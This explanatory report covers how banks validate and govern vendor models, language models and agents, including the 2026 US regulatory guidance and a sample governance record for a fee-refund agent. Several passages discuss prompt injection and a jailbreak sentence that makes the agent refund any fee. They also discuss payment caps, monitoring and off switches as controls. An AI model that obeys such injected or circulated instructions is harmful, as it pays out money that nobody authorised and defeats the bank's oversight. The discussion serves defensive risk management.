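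Validators can still learn a lot by testing a model whose internal workings they can't inspect. Suppose the vendor advertises that its model catches 76% of fraud. The bank can check this by running the model on last year's card payments, which include 1,000 confirmed frauds.

| Where the fraud took place | Confirmed frauds | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 600 | 468 | 78% |
| In shops | 400 | 152 | 38% |
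| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The vendor may have reported its figure honestly. If 95% of the frauds in its test were online, a model with these two rates would catch 76% of them all. The invented bank has far more fraud in shops, so it should keep its existing checks there and use the new model for online payments.

If the bank has been sending its confirmed frauds to the vendor, the vendor may have trained the model on some of the payments used in this test, which would make the results look too good. The bank needs the vendor to tell it the date of the latest training data, so that it can test on payments made afterwards.

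### Updates the bank did not choose

Vendors often update a product for all their customers at once. Suppose daily alerts from the fraud model suddenly drop from about 500 to 350. If nobody told the fraud team about an update, the team can't know whether criminals have moved elsewhere or the new version misses more fraud. With advance notice, the bank could run both versions on the same payments for two weeks and check the cases where the results differ.

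It is harder to check whether a language model has changed, because it often runs on the vendor's computers and the bank has no file to hash. The bank can instead ask it the same 200 test questions every night. If the model normally answers 95% correctly, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 90% would be worth investigating. The questions must stay private, or the vendor could end up training on them.

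The bank has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. These clauses would be worth asking for.

| Clause | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Thirty days' notice of changes, with the old version available in the meantime | To test the new version before relying on it |
| Facts for validators, including training dates and known weaknesses | To learn what testing can't reveal |
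| Permission to test the product, including attempts to break it | A standard license may forbid such attempts |
| Names of subcontractors, and the security standards they must meet | The vendor may run the model on another company's computers |
| No training on the bank's data without consent | Customers did not agree to it |
| Notice of security breaches and serious faults within 24 hours | To switch the model off in time |
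| Six months of continued service after either side ends the contract, and a copy of all logs | To find a replacement and answer later complaints |

American examiners have asked banks how they make sure that vendors and subcontractors meet the banks' own standards, and whether they have a plan for leaving a vendor after a security breach, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

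A small bank may not be able to get such terms from a large AI company. It could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The bank would then have a fixed file that it can hash, and nobody could update the model without the bank knowing. But it would have to run and secure the system itself, and might have to accept a weaker model.

### System cards as evidence

The system cards that AI companies publish for their large language models can run to hundreds of pages. A card typically reports how the model did on general tests, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and how well its safeguards worked. This information mainly concerns the model's danger to society, and a bank's validator needs different information.

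| What the bank's record needs | What a system card typically offers | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden uses | General rules on acceptable use | The one task the bank has in mind |
| Data | A broad description of training data | The policies and customer records the bank will supply |
| Test results | Scores on public tests | Results on the bank's own customers' questions |
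| Limits | Known tendencies, such as inventing facts | What staff should do about them |
| Version | The model as released | The version in use, with the bank's prompt and settings |

A card can still save validators some work. If it reports how often instructions hidden in a document tricked the model, a bank that plans to let the model read customers' emails should look at that figure first. But the developer was testing its own product, and the bank's prompt and tools could make the model easier or harder to trick.

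Disclosure also varies widely between companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI developers out of 100 for openness, had an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which a validator would normally examine early on. A high score would make a developer easier to deal with, but it wouldn't show that its model can do a particular job, such as handling a dispute over a late fee.

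### One model, many uses

It works better for a bank to approve each use of a language model separately than to approve the model itself. Unlike the loan model, which does one job, a language model can do hundreds, and the bank's staff will keep thinking of new ones. A single tier for the whole model would be too strict for most uses or too lax for a few.

| Use of the same language model | What an error could do | Tier | Approver |
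|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing internal policies for staff | Someone misreads a rule until they check the original | Low | Head of model risk |
| Drafting letters to customers for staff to edit | A customer gets wrong information if the editor misses it | Middle | Chief risk officer |
| Deciding on small refunds in the app | The bank wrongly refuses customers or pays out money | Top | Model risk committee |

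The three uses can share one assessment of the vendor and its contract, but each needs its own tests. The register should link the three, because an outage or a bad update at the vendor would affect them all on the same day.

Testing is harder too, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a validator asks whether a $35 late fee qualifies for a refund, and the model gets it wrong in one run out of ten. A single test would miss the fault 90% of the time. Asking ten times would expose it about 65% of the time, and asking 30 times about 96%.

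Many questions, like "Why did you charge me twice?", also have no single correct answer. Validators can score each reply against a short list of requirements, such as whether it gives the right amount and promises nothing the bank won't do. Two people should score the same sample separately. If they disagree on 20 replies out of 100, a difference of two or three points between versions of the system means very little.

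The bank therefore approves a combination of the model, the prompt (the bank's standing instructions), the documents the model can consult, the tools it can use and the permissions attached to those tools. The record should include all of these. Adding a sentence to the prompt can change the model's decisions as much as a refit would change the loan model's, and adding a tool can allow a system that previously only answered questions to move money.

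### The American position up to October 2026

In April, the American agencies left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2, describing both as novel and rapidly evolving. But in the footnote that excludes them, the Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. So a bank can't take the exclusion as permission to use these systems without controls.

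The exclusion can apply to only part of a product. If the invented bank used a language model to write refusal letters based on the loan model's results, SR 26-2 would cover the loan model but not the language model. The duty to give accurate reasons covers the whole letter, whichever model caused an error. The bank could avoid the problem by keeping one record for the whole process, with a part for each component.

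The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Even the opinion piece in American Banker that criticized the agencies for leaving AI to bankers says that rigidly applying the old guidance to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had called it guidance. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The finding was procedural and didn't make SR 11-7 enforceable, but it shows that a document's label is an unreliable guide to how much weight it carries.

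In April, the agencies promised a request for information to collect views before they decide whether to write guidance. The Daily Record still described the request as a plan in June. A bank that wants to comment should check whether the agencies have issued it since.

Three unnamed sources told The Daily Record that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map out their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and customer identity checks. Examiners asked whether a tool could access or infer data beyond its authorized limits, whether the bank had a kill switch, and who had the authority to intervene. They were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses.

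According to the same sources, supervisors relied on existing frameworks, including model risk management. This is hard to reconcile with the April exclusion, but many of the systems they asked about may have been ordinary machine learning, which SR 26-2 does cover. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". By July she was arguing for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

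State supervisors were quicker to publish something. On September 16 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026). It includes questions, documents to request and risk tiers, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The same article reports that states supervise about 79% of American banks. Each of those banks also has a federal supervisor. Many of them are small, so the guide covers a smaller share of the banking system's money than of its banks.

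A group of attorneys general went further and warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). In October, six unnamed people said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). Anand also reported the June story, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

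### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It took the term from an executive order published on October 2. The name is misleading because the definition doesn't require a system to outperform people, and even an ordinary chatbot counts as SI. A bank that uses "AI" in its policies and register doesn't need to rename everything, but it should make sure that staff recognize the new term when an examiner uses it.

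The framework is for examiners looking at any normal business use of SI, from credit decisions to customer service. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative AI and agents, since SR 26-2 already deals with other kinds. The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
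|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
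| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The purpose component is the most useful for anyone writing a record. Before a system goes live, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system is and isn't designed to do, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. This list comes from *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Model cards don't cover permissions or suspension because they were designed for models that only produce an output.

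The OCC also gives examiners an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors include not only consequences and autonomy but also whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the system's data is and how far its permissions extend. Reversibility and permissions are the main additions to the factors for ordinary models. The loan model, for example, has no permissions because it can only return a number.

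According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not assess themselves against it. Banks also don't have to define a separate appetite for SI risk, and examiners are not to treat SI as its own category of risk. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank for leaving out one of the sixteen components, but can still ask about each of them. Morrison Foerster observes that the text gives banks some insight into what examiners may consider. A bank will still have difficulty with an examiner if it can't explain who can switch off its refund agent.

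### A simple agent and an advanced drafting tool

The OCC thinks a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

Suppose the invented bank has an agent whose only rule is to move any balance above $2,000 from a customer's checking account to their savings account every night. An engineer accidentally changes the figure to $200. Overnight the agent moves an average of $700 for each of 6,000 customers, or $4.2 million. The bank can move the money back in the morning, but 300 customers have already missed a rent or loan payment.

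The bank also has an advanced language model that drafts 100 memos a week for staff. Five contain a serious mistake. Staff catch four of these memos before sending them on, and the fifth confuses people in a meeting until someone checks the figures.

| Factor | Savings agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical complexity | Very low | Very high |
| Ease of explaining an error | Easy: someone typed the wrong number | Often impossible |
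| Action without a person | Moves customers' money | None |
| Reversibility | Transfers yes, missed payments only partly | A colleague corrects the memo |
| People affected in one night | 6,000 | A few employees |

A bank that rated these two tools by complexity would rank them in the wrong order. Although one of them moved $4.2 million, SR 26-2 covers neither, so it would not help the bank.

The ranking depends on the details, though. The agent would do little harm if software limited it to ten transfers a night. The drafting model is safe only as long as somebody reads the drafts. If staff start pasting them into customer letters unchecked, the bank has a new use that nobody has approved.

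### A record for an agent that gives refunds

Suppose the invented bank wants an agent in its app to answer customers' questions about fees and refund up to $50 without anyone's approval. The agent's record might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Answer questions about account fees; refund a fee of up to $50 under the bank's refund policy |
| Uses not allowed | Disputed card payments, which have their own legal procedure; loans; closing accounts; advice |
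| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Model | Vendor's language model, version fixed by contract; 30 days' notice of changes |
| Prompt | Version 7, with its hash; only the owner's team may edit it, and a validator checks each edit |
| Data it can read | The refund policy, and 90 days of fees on the account of the customer who is logged in |
| Tools | Look up a fee; refund a fee; pass the conversation to staff |
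| Limits in the payment system | $50 per refund; one refund per customer every 30 days; $4,000 a day in total |
| When a person decides | Refunds over $50; any customer who asks for a person; messages in Spanish |
| Tests | 400 ordinary conversations, 384 decided correctly; 200 attempts to trick it, none successful |
| Known limit | Wrongly refused 6 of 40 customers who wrote in Spanish, against 6 of 360 who wrote in English |
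| Monitoring | Refund totals every hour; 200 fixed test questions every night; staff read 50 conversations a week, half of them refusals |
| Off switch | The duty manager can remove the refund tool at any time; customers then go to the staff queue |
| Log | Every message, prompt version, refund and reason, kept for as long as customers can complain |
| Needs new approval | A new model version, tool, data source or limit |
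| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The limits are set in the payment system as well as in the prompt. The model usually follows an instruction such as "never refund more than $50", but a persistent customer might get it to make an exception. The payment system will reject a $60 refund even if the model has approved it.

A limit of $50 per refund also doesn't limit the total. Suppose a customer finds a sentence that makes the agent refund any fee, and posts it online. If 5,000 people try it that evening, the bank could lose up to $250,000 in refunds that are each within the limit. With a daily cap of $4,000, it would lose at most $12,000 over a three-day weekend. The agent normally pays about 80 refunds a day averaging $25, for a total of $2,000, so the cap leaves room for a busy day.

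The test results need careful reading for the same reason. If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the same 95% standard that Ahmadi Achachlouei applied to validation agents. That figure assumes future attempts resemble the tests, but customers copy whatever works, so the rate could jump to nearly 100% after the first success. The cap therefore protects the bank better than another thousand tests would.

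Caps don't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Those mistakes save the bank money and don't appear in refund totals, so staff read refusals as well as payments. The agent did much worse in Spanish, with an error rate of 15% against 1.7%. Forty conversations is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that the bank sends Spanish messages to staff until the developers have found the cause.

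Morrison Foerster explains two levels of human control in the OCC's framework. With a human "in the loop", a person approves an action before it takes effect, as happens here for refunds over $50. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The duty manager is on the loop for small refunds, but can't read 300 conversations at once, so will usually see a bad refund only after the agent has paid it. That delay is acceptable for a $50 refund but would not be for a $40,000 loan.

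### Can validation fit a system that keeps changing?

Commentators disagree about whether banks should manage language models and agents by extending the rules for ordinary models. Those in favor argue that most of the work is the same, because someone still has to state the system's purpose, own it, test it independently and monitor it in use. American Banker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), an opinion piece, takes this view of examiners' tools. OSFI has in effect adopted it by applying the same principles to every kind of algorithm. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks shouldn't wait for regulators to speak, because they are still obliged to deal with the risks.

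The opposing argument is that validation tests the wrong things. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points out that the guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, whereas an agent produces actions. A validator can check whether an estimate is accurate, but for an action the bank needs to know whether someone authorized it, whether the bank can reverse it and how far its effects can reach. Sources told The Daily Record that the technology was moving much faster than regulators usually learn and write rules, so formal guidance could quickly become outdated. A validation report could also become outdated, because if the vendor replaces the model in May, tests from March don't cover the new one.

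Neither side has much evidence. Roval AI is a vendor with a commercial interest, although anyone can confirm its point about the definition by reading SR 26-2. The main argument for extending the rules is that the two kinds of work are similar, but the older rules did not prevent JPMorgan's losses on an ordinary model. There seem to be no public figures comparing how agents have performed in banks that validated them and in banks that didn't.

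The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Roval AI accepts that roles, policies, accountability and independent audit still apply to agents. And the existing approach already includes checks after release, since the loan model is monitored monthly and must be validated again after a material change. In the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, some principles of model risk management may be instructive, but a bank may adapt how often and how independently it tests a system to suit how fast the system changes, how much its output varies and how much it depends on models that a vendor keeps updating.

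Validators could divide the testing of systems like the refund agent into two parts. The agent's payment limits, tools and access to data are ordinary software that stays the same until someone at the bank changes it, so validators can test them thoroughly once and again after each change. The language model's answers need continual testing, because the vendor or the customers can cause them to change without any action by the bank. The more the bank can rely on fixed limits, the less it matters that its tests of the language model go out of date.

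This division works less well when an agent needs freedom to be useful. An agent that investigates suspected money laundering has to choose which records to search and how to interpret them, and a payment limit would not reveal that it had missed a criminal. Here the critics have the stronger argument, and the bank would do better to have a person review the cases the agent closes as well as the ones it reports.

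Banks could improve the evidence at little cost by having each agent's owner record, for every fault, whether validators found it before release, monitoring found it later, or a customer complained. If most faults appeared within days of a vendor's update, the bank would know to shift effort from the first validation to testing each new version.
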